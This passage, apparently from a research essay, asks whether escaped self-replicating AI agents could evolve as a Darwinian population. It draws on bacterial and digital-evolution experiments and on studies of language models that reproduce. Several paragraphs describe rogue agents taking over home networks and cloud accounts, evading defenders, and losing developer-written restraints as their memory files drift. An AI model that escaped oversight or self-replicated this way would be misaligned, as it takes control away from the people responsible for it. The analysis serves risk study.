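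Neither the resources needed for accurate copying nor random drift would limit fidelity very much in software. Copying a text file takes almost no computation, and a checksum, a short number computed from a file's contents, reveals nearly any error. Drift hides an advantage from selection only if it is smaller than roughly one divided by the effective population size. In an effective population of 100,000 agents, that is about one extra replica in 100,000. An agent that switched from summarizing its notes to copying the file could gain thousands of times more than that in one step.

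Faithful copying would still take time. Weights take hours or days to send between slow devices, so an agent that compressed them could reproduce sooner, though its line would lose detail only once. A long memory file also takes time to read. If an agent read at 0.39 tokens a second, the speed at which Zhou and Freeman's television boxes generated text, it would need about two hours to read 200 lines of 15 tokens each. On such hardware, the time saved by a short summary could outweigh the lost detail, and selection might favour losing some of the notes.

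### When copying becomes perfect

In *The irony of natural selection* (Why Evolution Is True, 2015), the biologist Jerry Coyne remarks that selection would bring itself to a halt if it eliminated mutation. He thinks the most likely reason mutation persists is that selection cannot build a perfect repair system. That obstacle doesn't apply to computer files, and in experiments some populations of reproducing language models have switched off their own mutation.

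*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) uses a model from the biologist Richard Dawkins that shows how adaptation can fail when variation stops. A lock has 23 wheels, each with 26 letters, and opens on one phrase. Someone who spins all the wheels at random once a second would need about 10²⁵ years to find it. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the search takes around ten minutes. If correct letters slip too often, the search becomes effectively random again, which is Arthur's version of the error threshold. The lock also never opens if all the wheels stop turning while some still show wrong letters.

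Agents can copy a file exactly when they reproduce and edit it in between, which organisms can't do with their genes, so high fidelity need not end variation. Whether selection would then favour agents that stopped editing depends on whether the average edit helps or harms. The reduction principle rests on the fact that most mutations that affect fitness are harmful. In Zhou and Freeman's experiment, the notes that successive instances added helped, at least over six generations. If that held outside the experiment, a lineage that stopped editing its notes would fall behind. But it would outcompete the others if most later edits were mistakes, or if the notes were already about as good as they could be.

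Coyne doubts that organisms keep some errors on purpose, as insurance against a changing environment, because repair enzymes cannot tell a useful mutation from a harmful one. He also doubts that the higher mutation rates of stressed bacteria are an adaptation. Agents could do both deliberately, by testing a change before keeping it and by trying new methods only when old ones fail. Such changes are directed variation, which people or agents introduce because they expect it to help. They would keep V up, but selection would explain less of the improvement.

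Arthur's model also works with a single lock. Arthur argues from this that adaptation can accumulate in things that persist without reproducing, such as a grove of aspen that has grown from one plant for thousands of years. One escaped agent that ran for months and kept whatever helped it stay running could improve in the same way, so improvement in escaped agents is weak evidence that they form a Darwinian population.

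### Exchange between agents, and separate lineages

The calculations so far assume that a trait passes only from parent to replica. Agents could also share notes or code with agents that are not their offspring. Biologists call this horizontal transmission, and bacteria do it with genes. If agents shared freely, it would be hard to pick out lineages, which are lines of replicas connected by descent.

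In 2002 the microbiologist Carl Woese proposed that the first cells were simple and loosely organized, and that a gene from one would usually work in another. Genes moved so freely that no cell had a stable line of ancestors, and the whole community shared useful new traits. As cells grew more complex, their parts came to depend on one another, so a foreign part was more likely to do harm than good. Exchange became less important, and new traits arose and stayed mainly within lines of descent. Woese called this transition the Darwinian threshold and thought that the main branches of cellular life crossed it separately. His proposal is an inference from the genes of living organisms, and biologists still disagree about how much exchange there was.

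Sharing between agents hinders selection much more when the shared parts depend on each other, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose replicas copy everything perfectly, and then, for each note, each agent has a chance h of replacing its version with that of a random agent. Carriers of a useful note lose it as often as other agents pick it up, so sharing does not change how common the note is, and selection can still spread it. Now suppose that two notes help only when an agent has both, again with a 1.5-fold advantage. While the pair is rare, almost every swap by an agent that has it breaks it up, so the pair spreads only if 1.5 × (1 − h)² is greater than 1, which means h must be below 18 percent. For ten notes that work only together, with the same advantage, h must be below 4 percent.

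Free exchange thus lets selection improve separate parts but not combinations of them. Like Woese's early cells, today's agents can often use each other's parts. A harness written for one model often runs with another, and a plain-text note can help almost any agent that reads it. A rogue AI population might cross a Darwinian threshold if its agents came to rely on notes and tools that worked only together, because agents would then do better by taking everything from one parent.

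Theory does not settle whether selection would reduce exchange before that point. Under the reduction principle, selection in a constant environment favours less mutation, recombination and migration. But Altenberg describes exceptions when a modifier controls only part of the process that alters inheritance. In some models, for example, selection favours more recombination when mutations keep arising, an idea that some biologists have used to explain sex. *Evolution in changing environments* extends the theory to environments that fluctuate at random, and starts from the finding that variable conditions can favour mechanisms that increase diversity. Escaped agents would face such conditions if defenders kept closing the routes they used, because a note that worked last month might now be useless, while a stranger's note might be useful.

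### Selection with imperfect inheritance

Bourrat (2019), in *In What Sense Can There Be Evolution by Natural Selection*, shows that whether more faithful copying makes a population more Darwinian depends on what one means by evolution by natural selection. Bourrat imagines two individuals, one 2 units tall with two offspring and the other 4 units tall with four. Each offspring resembles its parent but does not match it exactly, and the average height rises from 3 in the parents to 3.38 in the offspring.

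These figures alone do not show whether selection has acted. The taller parent may be taller only because it lives on richer ground, and its offspring may settle nearby. In that case the six offspring have the same inherited makeup and there has been no selection, as with Godfrey-Smith's animals born in a good spot. Alternatively, inherited differences may cause the differences in height, with some distortion in copying. Exact copies would then have averaged 3.33, so selection explains 0.33 of the rise and distortion the remaining 0.05.

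Bourrat classes such distortion as mutation, a process separate from selection, so a population in which only selection operates must have perfect inheritance. Bourrat calls looking at selection alone the pure perspective. Godfrey-Smith takes what Bourrat calls the contextual perspective and asks whether selection operates alongside other processes, which it can do with imperfect inheritance. Bourrat considers both perspectives legitimate, but the ideal population differs between them. The purest case of selection is a population that copies without error and adds no new variation, which is some distance from the paradigm corner.

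Bourrat also refines the test for whether success depends on intrinsic traits. In one example, two organisms are equally prone to a disease, but only one happens to catch it, uses up its fat fighting it off and leaves fewer offspring. Body fat is an intrinsic trait, yet Bourrat attributes the difference in offspring to something like drift, because it began with bad luck. Memory files are hard to classify this way. An agent may have a valuable password in its notes only because of where somebody first ran it, so its own early success comes from luck. But once its replicas receive exact copies of the file, the password behaves much like a mutation, which also arises by accident and which selection can act on starting with the next generation.

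### Where selection pushes a population

Selection tends to raise copying fidelity, H, wherever copying loses something useful and replicas inherit the method of copying. It tends to lower variation, V, because it removes inferior variants and, through the reduction principle, can shut off the supply of new ones. S may rise and then fall. While agents differ in some skill, such as obtaining accounts, that skill affects which of them reproduce, but once they all have it, location and luck matter more again. The competition parameter, α, rises as agents fill the available machines, which requires only population growth.

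C (the smoothness of the fitness landscape) and I (integration) would not steadily rise or fall. Bull and colleagues show that when errors become too frequent, a population can shift to a type that reproduces more slowly but is harmed less by each error. The landscape around such a type is smoother, but the type is less well adapted. Integration rises if agents do better with parts that suit one another, but selection can also favour agents that run on any available model, since an agent tied to one model stops when that model is no longer available.

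No general law therefore makes populations become fully Darwinian. Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Connectionism*, explain why such a law would be surprising. Evolution changes the processes that produce variation, the environment that selects and the units that inherit, but selection acts on present success. Without selection at some higher level, these changes seem as likely to hinder later adaptation as to help it. Watson and colleagues think evolution can sometimes improve its own capacity to adapt, much as a neural network learns patterns that help with new examples, but that this depends on how the parts of a population relate to one another and is not guaranteed.

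Selection between whole lineages could favour those that keep varying. Coyne considers the possibility that mutation persists because species that perfected their DNA repair died out when conditions changed. He finds this improbable, because species would have to disappear faster than selection within them drove mutation down. Frank describes the biologist Leigh Van Valen's model of a similar contest, in which asexual species keep arising from sexual ones but die out more often. If asexual species arise at rate μ and have a disadvantage s, they settle at about μ/s of all species.

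The same calculation applies to agents. If 1 percent of variable lineages froze their notes each month, and frozen lineages died out 5 percentage points faster than the rest, about a fifth of lineages would be frozen at any time. If 5 percent froze each month, frozen lineages would take over. This kind of selection needs many separate lineages that last long enough to compete, so it could not start in a population whose agents still swapped notes freely.

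## Laboratory populations that became more Darwinian

In experiments published since 2014, the microbiologist Paul Rainey and colleagues have made separate lineages of bacteria compete, selecting groups that at first had no reliable way of reproducing as groups. Other researchers have watched computer programs evolve, in some cases from random code. Several of these populations gained features of the paradigm case. In some, the researchers caused part of the change themselves, and which part they caused matters for the case of AI agents.

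### Bacteria that came to reproduce as groups

*Pseudomonas fluorescens* is a bacterium that needs oxygen. In an unshaken glass vial, the cells soon use up the oxygen in the broth. Mutants that overproduce a glue then have an advantage, because their daughter cells stay joined and form a mat at the surface, where there is air. Making glue uses resources that cells could spend on growth, so mutants that stop making it, which biologists call cheats, spread within the mat until it weakens and collapses.

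In *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014) used the cheats as a means of reproduction. Each generation started with one type of glue-making cell in a fresh vial. After six days, the mat had to be intact and contain some cheats. The researchers moved the cheats to a new vial and gave them three days to produce new glue-makers. A single colony of the most common glue-making type then founded the next mat.

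At first, every step depended on a chance mutation. The researchers ran 120 lines this way, and all of them died out by the sixth generation, mostly because the mats had not produced enough cheats in time. The researchers then added competition by dividing 120 lines into 15 sets of eight and replacing each line that failed with a randomly chosen survivor from the same set. About five lines in each set failed every generation. After ten generations, selection had produced lines that left more offspring mats than their ancestors did, but each mat contained fewer cells.

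The most successful line had evolved a genetic switch. A mutation in a DNA repair gene had made copying errors common in runs of the DNA letter G, and one of these runs lies in a gene that controls glue production. An error that adds a letter to the run disables the gene and turns the cell into a cheat, and a later error that removes the extra letter turns glue production back on. When the researchers restored the repair gene, the line became slower and less reliable at completing the cycle.

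The researchers set two of Godfrey-Smith's parameters directly. They created the bottleneck (B) by founding each mat from one colony, and competition between groups (α) by replacing failed lines with surviving ones. The switch came from the bacteria and raised heredity (H) at the level of groups, since a mat that reliably made dispersing cells had offspring that did so too. Reproductive specialization (G) came from both the bacteria and the protocol, because cheats arise in any mat but the protocol made them the only way to start the next one.

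A bottleneck and competition between lines alone were not enough. In a parallel treatment, the researchers discarded the cheats and started both phases with glue-makers, so that a mat reproduced much as if a piece had broken off. The groups improved there too, but improvement in the individual cells explains the whole gain.

Hammerschmidt and colleagues described their main result as a decoupling of group fitness from cell fitness. Their measurements don't depend on this description, which has not held up well. *The effect of bottleneck size on evolution in nested Darwinian populations* (Nitschke, Black and colleagues, 2023) cites work showing that cell fitness and group fitness are always equal when measured over the same events. The cells in evolved mats multiplied less over six days, but their descendants lasted longer. Hammerschmidt, Rose and Rainey themselves later worked with Bourrat,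 Doulcier and colleagues on *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (2022), which discusses the limits of the decoupling metaphor.

### Structure imposed from outside

Rainey calls this kind of arrangement ecological scaffolding, in which the surroundings give groups Darwinian properties they lack on their own. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) gives the example of reeds in a pond. One cell settles on each reed and grows into a mat. The reeds stand apart, so the mats stay separate and can differ from one another. When a mat sinks, cells from another mat can settle on the empty reed and grow into a mat like the one they came from. The mats vary, reproduce and resemble their parents, although no cell has any inherited capacity for group life.

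Rainey and two co-authors turned this idea into a mathematical model in 2020, and Nitschke and colleagues extended it. Cells live in patches, each with a fixed supply of food. They eat, divide and leave waste, which eventually kills them faster than they can divide. At regular intervals some cells move to fresh patches, mostly from the patches with the most living cells. If the move comes long after the food has run out, patches of fast-growing cells have crashed, while patches of slower cells still hold many survivors. Slow growth therefore spreads, even though faster cells outcompete slower ones inside any patch that contains both. If the move comes while food is still plentiful, fast cells do better both within and between patches.

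In the original model, a single cell founded each patch. Nitschke and colleagues found that with slightly larger founding groups, slow growth still evolved, but took longer. Above a certain group size, which depended on conditions inside the patch, faster growth evolved instead. When the size of founding groups varied at random, even a small chance of a group with few founders was enough for slow growth to evolve.

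An example with agents shows why the number of founders matters. Suppose agents share a home network, and a careless type copies itself twice as often as a careful type but attracts attention that gets the whole network cleaned. Nine careful agents and one careless one start a network. After the careful agents have doubled five times and the careless ones ten times, there are 288 careful agents and 1,024 careless ones. If one agent picked at random founds the next network, there is a 22 percent chance that it is careful. With ten founders, the chance that all of them are careful is about one in four million, so selection between networks has almost no entirely careful networks to favour.

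Keeping groups separate matters as much between generations as within them. In *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity*, Rose, Hammerschmidt and colleagues (2020) changed one step of the *Pseudomonas* life cycle. After the mat phase, they pooled the dispersing cells from all the surviving mats in a set of eight and started the next phase in every vial from the mixture. A single colony still founded each mat. After ten generations, the groups were no better at leaving offspring than their ancestors, while the cells had become more numerous. Mats that produced the most dispersing cells dominated the pool, so the vials soon held much the same types and differed too little for selection between them to matter.

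### Whether the gains last

Groups that depend on a scaffold stop being Darwinian when it disappears, unless they have evolved their own way of holding together and reproducing. *Individuality Through Ecology* (2024) calls this step endogenization and gives the example of cells that evolve a material to bind themselves together once nothing external does. *Stability of Ecologically Scaffolded Traits During Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* (2023) models when it can happen. The group traits that outlast a temporary scaffold are those based on interactions between members. Where conditions vary from place to place, scaffolding works only in a limited "Goldilocks" zone, but groups that become self-sufficient there can spread beyond it.

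Two experiments suggest that some traits outlast the conditions that produced them. In *De novo origins of multicellularity in response to predation*, researchers exposed five populations of single-celled algae to predators for about 750 generations. Simple multicellular forms evolved in two of the five and in none of the predator-free controls, and those forms persisted through four years without predators. In *Bacteria evolve macroscopic multicellularity*, researchers broke up clusters of bacteria and moved pieces to fresh medium by hand. Clusters of an evolved strain later produced new clusters without this help when they reached fresh nutrients.

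The *Pseudomonas* switch had a more mixed record. Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages*, took the best line from 2014 through ten more generations, both with its switch and with the switch removed. They used ordinary vials and wider ones, where mats collapsed more often. In the wide vials, the lines whose switch had been removed evolved a new one by the second generation, through a mutation in a different repair gene. Without the new switch, all of them would have died out by the third generation.

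In ordinary vials, the lines that kept their switch did so well that few died, and their mats then became more likely to collapse. Doulcier and colleagues suggest that with few lines failing, selection acted mainly on the cells within each line, which weakened traits that had helped the group. A population can therefore become less Darwinian at the group level because its groups are succeeding.

### Programs that copy themselves

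Experiments with programs go back to Tierra, in which the ecologist Thomas Ray filled a simulated computer with copies of a self-copying program he had written. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes how the copies mutated and competed for processor time and memory, and some became parasites on others. Avida, a later system, is similar but gives extra running time to programs that perform useful calculations. Because both start from a hand-written ancestor, neither can show how reliable copying begins.

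In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started without a hand-written self-replicator. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random characters, in a modified version of a very simple programming language in which only ten of the 256 possible characters are instructions. In each round, the system paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end and ran the result, which could overwrite either half. It then split each pair and returned both programs to the soup. Nothing scored the programs or rewarded any behaviour.

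Self-copying programs took over the soup in 40 percent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. The programs themselves produced this jump from almost no heredity to a good deal of it. But the researchers had built in competition by fixing the soup's size, so every copy replaced something else. Variation fell sharply when the copiers took over. In one run, the researchers tagged all eight million characters to trace their descent, and a few tags came to dominate once a copier had spread.

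Whether self-copying programs emerge also depends on the programming language. They are possible in one very minimal language, but none has arisen there, probably because the shortest ones are much longer than in languages where they have emerged. Heredity can also collapse after it begins. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe an older system, Coreworld, whose creators seeded it with a fairly complex self-copying program. The program failed to take over, and its own copying errors eventually wiped it out, much as one would expect from the error threshold.

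The 2024 paper credited interaction between programs with producing most of the copiers. Some of the same researchers have since revised this. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a test that recognizes a self-copying program without waiting for it to spread. In the soup, the first copier appeared after an average of about five million tested programs. Drawing programs at random took 29 million, but only 450,000 when the researchers made half the characters instructions. With suitable odds, random drawing was therefore at least as good as interaction at finding copiers. Interaction was still necessary for a copier to spread, since a program that never interacts with another has nowhere to put its copies.

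### When selection removes too much variation

A population that already copies well may become less like a paradigm Darwinian population. In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) fixed the mutation rate of Avida programs at 15 different levels and let each population evolve for about 15,000 generations. Programs adapted best at about 4.6 mutations per program per generation. The researchers then let the rate itself vary and be inherited, starting some populations at 10 mutations and others at 0.001.

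Both sets of populations ended with rates orders of magnitude below the best one. Those that began at a rate of 10 passed through the best rate on the way down. On a logarithmic scale, they reached a final fitness of 4.6 and the others reached 1.2, compared with 14.5 for populations held at the best rate. Selection within the populations raised H and lowered V well past the point that suited long-term adaptation.

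Harmful mutations immediately reduce the number of offspring a program leaves, while useful ones may take many generations to appear. In direct contests, programs that never mutated drove programs with the best mutation rate extinct within 40 generations in all 50 runs. Populations evolved mutation rates close to the best one on a simple fitness landscape with no valleys or only a narrow one, but far below it on a landscape with a wide valley, meaning a series of poor combinations between two good ones. A smooth landscape (high C) therefore helped to preserve variation.

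The wait for a useful mutation explains much of this. In one test, a line that mutated at a quarter of the best rate won 24 of 250 contests when all members of both lines started on the near side of the valley. It won none when the researchers started a single member of the other line on the far side.

Selection can also favour more variation if lineages die out for lack of it. Barnett, Meister and Rainey (2025), in *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, again required lines of *Pseudomonas* to alternate between making glue and not making it, and replaced those that failed. In one set of eight lines that went through 80 alternations, a seven-letter stretch of DNA in one gene came to be repeated, and each extra repeat made copying slip more often at that spot. With six copies in a row, the local mutation rate was about 10,000 times the original, while the genome-wide rate stayed the same.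 Failures fell from 26 percent of alternations to 10 percent.

The contrast with Avida is more likely due to how quickly lines were penalized for varying too little than to changing conditions alone. Clune and colleagues also tried environments that changed periodically, and mutation rates still evolved to be too low. In Barnett and colleagues' experiment, a line that failed to produce the right mutant within days died and a rival took its place, so too little variation harmed a line as quickly as too much. The surviving line also avoided most of the usual harm from mutation, because it varied at one useful spot and copied everything else as faithfully as before.

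### What carries over to AI agents

Scaffolding requires separate patches, repeated movement between them and few founders. Home devices might provide all three. Each home network has limited computing power, and a single agent can found a new population by copying itself. Cloud hosting would separate groups much less. An agent with an account could start many replicas at once, and all of them could read the same storage, so groups would have no boundaries unless the agents set them up.

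Even agents on separate networks could post notes where others read them, which would resemble the pooled treatment in Rose and colleagues' experiment. The notes that agents copy most readily would then spread best, whether or not they help a group of agents survive. It would be hard for selection to produce anything that benefits only the group.

The bacteria had to move on because their mats collapsed. A computer doesn't wear out in the same way, so an agent could stay until an owner replaced the device or a defender cleaned it. Removal would therefore have the same effect as mat collapse in the vials. If removal were very rare, selection would act mostly within groups, as it apparently did in the ordinary vials of Doulcier and colleagues.

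Selection between networks would also be slow. Ten generations of mats took 140 days, but if a home network lasted six months between cleanings, ten generations of networks would take five years. Meanwhile, agents that copied themselves every few days could change a great deal within each network.

Scaffolding could work sooner on the parts of a single agent. Rainey describes an experiment with 60 communities of bacteria, each starting with equal numbers of red and green fluorescent cells. Every 48 hours, the experimenters kept the 30 communities closest to an even mix and used two samples from each to start new ones. Nothing linked the red and green cells except that the experimenters moved them together, but the mixture persisted for 35 rounds. When the experimenters chose communities at random instead, green cells took over every one.

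A routine that copies an agent's whole directory would do the same for weights, harness and memory, even if they came from different sources. Agents whose parts worked well together could then pass on the combination. Rainey expects continued selection on such communities to produce partners that stay together without outside help, but the colour experiment did not show this. Agents might reach that point faster, since one of them could deliberately write the copying routine and its replicas could inherit it.

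The Avida result suggests that if agents depended on long chains of steps in which one bad edit makes the whole chain fail, selection could favour those that stopped changing their notes and harness, at the expense of later improvement. Directed variation might prevent this, because an agent that changes several lines together can cross a fitness valley in one step, which shortens the wait that favoured low mutation rates in Avida. If defenders kept closing off old methods, they would add the kind of penalty that preserved variation in Barnett and colleagues' bacteria, provided some lineages survived each change.

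A similar change has happened in cells without an experimenter. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, points to transmissible cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish, whose cells escaped the controls of the body they arose in and now pass from animal to animal as evolving lineages. The cell lineages in an ordinary tumour die with the animal, like those in Sterelny's worker ant. Transmissible cancers can reach new hosts, which escaped agents would also need to do from the start.

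## Experiments with language models that reproduce

None of the populations described so far contained language models. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, published in November 2026, Arend Hintze, who studies artificial life at Dalarna University in Sweden, built language models that produce further models. Hintze checked whether the offspring could reproduce in turn, whether they inherited their parents' changes, whether selection improved them and what resources each copy required. The answers depend on how a model reproduces. Hintze distinguishes five modes and tested three. Other researchers had already shown that agents can use a fourth, copying their own weight files. Nobody has yet tried the fifth, in which the copy is also fine-tuned, or trained further.

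| Mode | What offspring inherit | Where variation comes from | Cost of a copy | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weight file | The weights, exactly | Nowhere | Copying a file | Agents make working copies, but identical copies give selection nothing to act on. |
| Written genome, with new training each generation | A text | Errors in writing out the text | Training a small model | Copying became accurate. A trait under selection reached a perfect score, and other content decayed. |
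| Weights as genome | The weights | Random changes, made by a program that the weights produce | Copying a file | Populations died out, stopped varying, or improved a little and stalled. |
| Teaching | The genome and part of the parent's abilities | Errors in writing out the text | Billions of tokens and days of computing | Offspring copied the genome almost exactly but recovered only about a third of the parent's margin over chance on benchmarks. |
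| Copying and fine-tuning | The weights and a body of training text | Changes to the text | One round of fine-tuning | Not tested |

### Reproducing through a written genome

A language model cannot normally read its own weights, so Hintze used an idea that the mathematician John von Neumann had for machines that build copies of themselves. Such a machine carries a description of itself, which it both follows to build its offspring and copies into the offspring. In Hintze's models, the description is a program of a few thousand characters, called the genome. The parent writes out the genome in response to a fixed phrase. Running the program creates a blank network and trains it to write out the same program in response to the same phrase.

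The model writes one character at a time and samples each from its own probabilities, so it occasionally writes a wrong one, and these errors are the mutations. Every program runs in a closed computing environment that Hintze calls the box. The box cuts the models off from the internet and prevents offspring from reading their parent's weights, so a parent can pass on only its genome.

The first ancestor model in Hintze's experiments had about 1.2 million parameters. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of the 20 offspring were exact copies. The others contained errors, all of them fatal, because one wrong character usually breaks a program. To find out whether offspring could inherit a mutation, Hintze added about 1,000 characters of comments, which computers ignore. A mutant then appeared with the word "ever" misspelled in a comment. All 20 of its offspring had the same misspelling, and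 so did all 20 offspring of one of those.

Selection needs mutations that change a model gradually, so Hintze wrote a second ancestor that stored its training settings in 48 short lines of arithmetic. Damage to one line changes a setting slightly but leaves the program working. Hintze also deliberately made this ancestor copy itself inaccurately, and only 5.5 percent of its offspring were exact copies. A population of 100 such models competed. Each received 40 trillion arithmetic operations per generation, used some of them to train itself, and used one trillion of the remainder to produce each offspring. Hintze drew the next generation of 100 at random from all the offspring, without separately scoring the models.

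After 16 generations, 92 percent of offspring were exact copies. Two mutations account for the rise in exact copying, and all 88 working models in the last generation had inherited both. Each mutation deleted a line break, which joined two of the genome's 48 lines and disabled them. One mutation widened the network and the other raised its learning rate, so the model memorized its genome better in the same amount of training.

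The mutation that widened the network increased the computation needed for training from 15.6 trillion operations to 18.5 trillion. Its carrier therefore left 21 offspring, compared with the ancestor's 24, but 12 of the 21 were exact copies, compared with 2 of the 24. Accurate copying spread even though it reduced the number of offspring, as one would expect when most inaccurate copies are useless. However, the population came close to dying out, with only 7 to 12 of its 100 models working in generations 1 to 3, and a single run doesn't show how often such poor copiers would survive long enough to improve.

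In an earlier run, Hintze had picked parents in proportion to how few resources they used to reproduce, without checking that their offspring worked. By generation 17, a mutant that had destroyed its own settings, and so barely trained its network, filled 99 of the 100 parent places. Its offspring couldn't reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation. The selection rule caused this failure, because in an open environment such a mutant would leave no grandchildren and no rule would give it its rivals' places. The same failure could more easily happen if a developer bred agents for a convenient measure of success.

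### What decays without selection

Because an agent would inherit more than the instructions for copying itself, Hintze added other content to the genomes of three lineages. In each lineage, a few offspring competed at every step and the best one became the next parent, even if it was worse than the model it replaced.

One genome included an abridged short story that had no function. Selection favoured accurate copying that used little computation, and over 300 steps the computation needed per copy fell more than 20,000-fold. The network lost its attention layer, the component that lets a language model relate each word to earlier ones. Reproducing a fixed text doesn't require attention, because a table of which character belongs in each position is enough. The story lost its title, some of its words became garbled, and it shrank from 2,141 characters to 1,282, which further reduced the computation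 needed for later copies.

Another genome included 100 facts written as questions and answers, and keeping them correct gave no advantage. After 300 steps, 26 of the 100 lines had mutated, and the model answered 84 of the questions. Each line was therefore copied with about 99.9 percent fidelity at each step. In the calculations on memory files above, the same accuracy let a 200-line file persist if, unlike here, its carriers had a modest advantage.

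In the third lineage, selection favored skill at a simple game. The player must catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. A blind spot between its sensors keeps it from telling them apart at a glance, so it has to remember what it saw. A table of 64 letters in the genome determines how it moves. The ancestor got 47.5 percent of trials right, about the same as a random table. Within eight steps the lineage passed 77.5 percent, the best possible score without memory, and it reached a perfect score at step 107, after 75 minutes on one graphics processor.

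Hintze wrote this ancestor's training routine so that about 4 of the 64 letters changed in each offspring. Everywhere else, 16 of 20 offspring were identical to their parent. Barnett and colleagues' bacteria evolved a similar combination of frequent mutation at one useful spot and faithful copying elsewhere, whereas Hintze designed it. Simulated lineages improved about as fast when an ordinary program, rather than the language model, mutated the same table.

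Selection in this lineage depended only on the game score, so even its copying machinery decayed. An early mutation doubled the resources needed to make a copy. At step 97, another damaged the routine that varied the table, leaving the routine unable to write three of its twelve letters.

Similar decay could affect an escaped agent's memory file. If agents summarized or rewrote their notes each time they replicated, notes that helped them obtain machines would tend to last. Instructions that didn't affect replication would gradually disappear, including any that a developer had written to restrain the agent, and instructions that reduced replication would disappear faster. Copying the file exactly would prevent the gradual loss.

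### Weights as the genome

Training a new network in every generation takes a lot of computation, so Hintze also tried populations whose members inherited their parent's weights. Each network had 10,761 weights and wrote out a program that copied them with occasional random changes. The program also contained the table for the block-catching game, and networks with better scores left more offspring on average. Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 networks at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, copies averaged about one changed weight, and at the lowest, about one copy in 30 had any change.

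The working networks improved from a starting score of 50 percent to an average of only 57 to 60 percent, depending on the mutation rate. The best population reached 77 percent by generation 1,400. Meanwhile, more and more networks lost the ability to copy themselves. At the highest mutation rate, 75 of the 100 populations died out. At the lower rates, the share of working networks fell from about 90 percent to between 26 and 75 percent.

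Biologists call this a mutational meltdown, in which harmful mutations build up in a small population faster than selection removes them. About 70 percent of the text each network wrote was code for copying, so a change that affected the text was more likely to damage copying than to alter the game table.

Another twelve populations at the highest mutation rate avoided this because they stopped varying. In each, nearly every working network had come to write two extra characters in the line of code that changes the weights. These characters turned the rest of the line into a comment, which the computer skipped, so offspring were exact copies of their parents. The same two characters appeared independently in all twelve populations and spread because their carriers produced no broken mutants.

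Hintze tried to prevent populations from freezing into exact copying by giving zero fitness to any offspring identical to its parent, and all 80 populations under that rule died out. The frozen populations had perfect heredity but no new variation. Heredity is one of the features of a paradigm Darwinian population, but perfecting it had made these populations more marginal cases.

### Whether such evolution limits itself

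Hintze concludes that Darwinian evolution in these replicators may limit itself, because a language model can set its own mutation rate to zero. The frozen populations are good evidence that this can happen. Whether it would happen in general depends on how many resources accurate copying takes and on whether the process that varies useful traits can also damage the copying machinery.

In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* (2024), Boaz Shvartzman and Yoav Ram describe a comparable experiment in which accurate copying did involve a trade-off. They evolved 1,000 small neural networks for 6,000 generations. Each network had to recognize handwritten digits, and its performance determined its number of offspring. It also had to copy a 100-bit genome that described its own design. An inherited setting divided the training effort between the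 two tasks.

The average mutation rate fell 175-fold, to 0.04 errors per copy, which still leaves around 40 mutants in every generation of 1,000. New mutations kept taking over the population, roughly one every 585 generations in the later part of the experiment.

The two tasks shared the same limited network, so improving one could worsen the other. One mutation reassigned a layer from copying to digit recognition, which raised recognition accuracy from 93 to 96 percent. It also raised the mutation rate from under 0.02 errors per copy to 5.5, and only 6 percent of the carrier's offspring worked. Several mutations that made copying more accurate spread although they slightly reduced digit recognition. Shvartzman and Ram suggest that the mutation rate might have fallen further with more time, so its slow decline had not necessarily reached a limit when the experiment ended.

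An escaped agent can copy a file exactly without losing any of its other abilities, so Hintze's frozen populations are the closer comparison. But the networks in those populations had disabled the only process that changed their weights, including the weights responsible for disabling it. A chance error in writing out the program might have restored the process, although Hintze ended these runs after 20 generations without a change. An agent that copied its notes exactly could start editing them again at any time. In Avida, too, the mutation rate could always change again. Clune and colleagues found that a fall in the rate tends to reinforce itself, because it lengthens the wait for useful mutations, although the rate rose for a time in populations that started with very few mutations.

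The meltdown, too, may have happened because the experiment exposed the copying machinery to mutation. In *Nature-Inspired Population-Based Evolution of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) evolved populations of up to 40 versions of a language model with 2 billion parameters. They merged the versions' adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, changed some values at random and kept the versions that did best on a task. Accuracy rose by up to 54.8 percent over the best starting version. An outside algorithm did all the copying, so no mutation could break it. Weights can therefore improve through evolution when the copying machinery is safe from mutation. An escaped agent's copying machinery would be only partly protected, since the command that copies a file is part of the operating system but the agent needs working weights to issue it.

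Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, made small random changes to the weights of pretrained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In larger models, a greater share of these changes improved performance on reasoning tasks, though changes that helped on one task tended to hurt on others. This suggests that the fitness landscape is smoother around a large model than around a network of 10,761 weights that has memorized a program, so random mutation would do less damage to the large model.

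However, the improvements may have little to do with the weights. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, kept a model's weights unchanged and gave each version a fixed random preference for some tokens over others. They selected the versions that did best on a small test set and had them vote on each answer. On one set of mathematics problems, this raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 63.3 to 81.3 percent, compared with 74.7 percent for the same number of versions with changed weights. Versions with changed weights did about as well when there were five times as many of them. Dufour and colleagues do not rule out that small changes to a model's weights can produce useful variants, but one replica could not inherit gains that come from 50 versions voting. Neither experiment followed a model through generations of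 accumulating changes, so how a large model would respond to them remains unknown.

### Teaching a real model

The small networks in these experiments could do little beyond writing out their genomes. To see whether a model with general abilities could reproduce, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters. Its genome could not hold everything the model had learned in training, so the parent also generated a large amount of text. A new network with random weights trained on this text to match the parent's predictions, and also trained on the genome. Qwen3-0.6B was too small to write such a genome unaided, so Hintze fine-tuned it to produce one.

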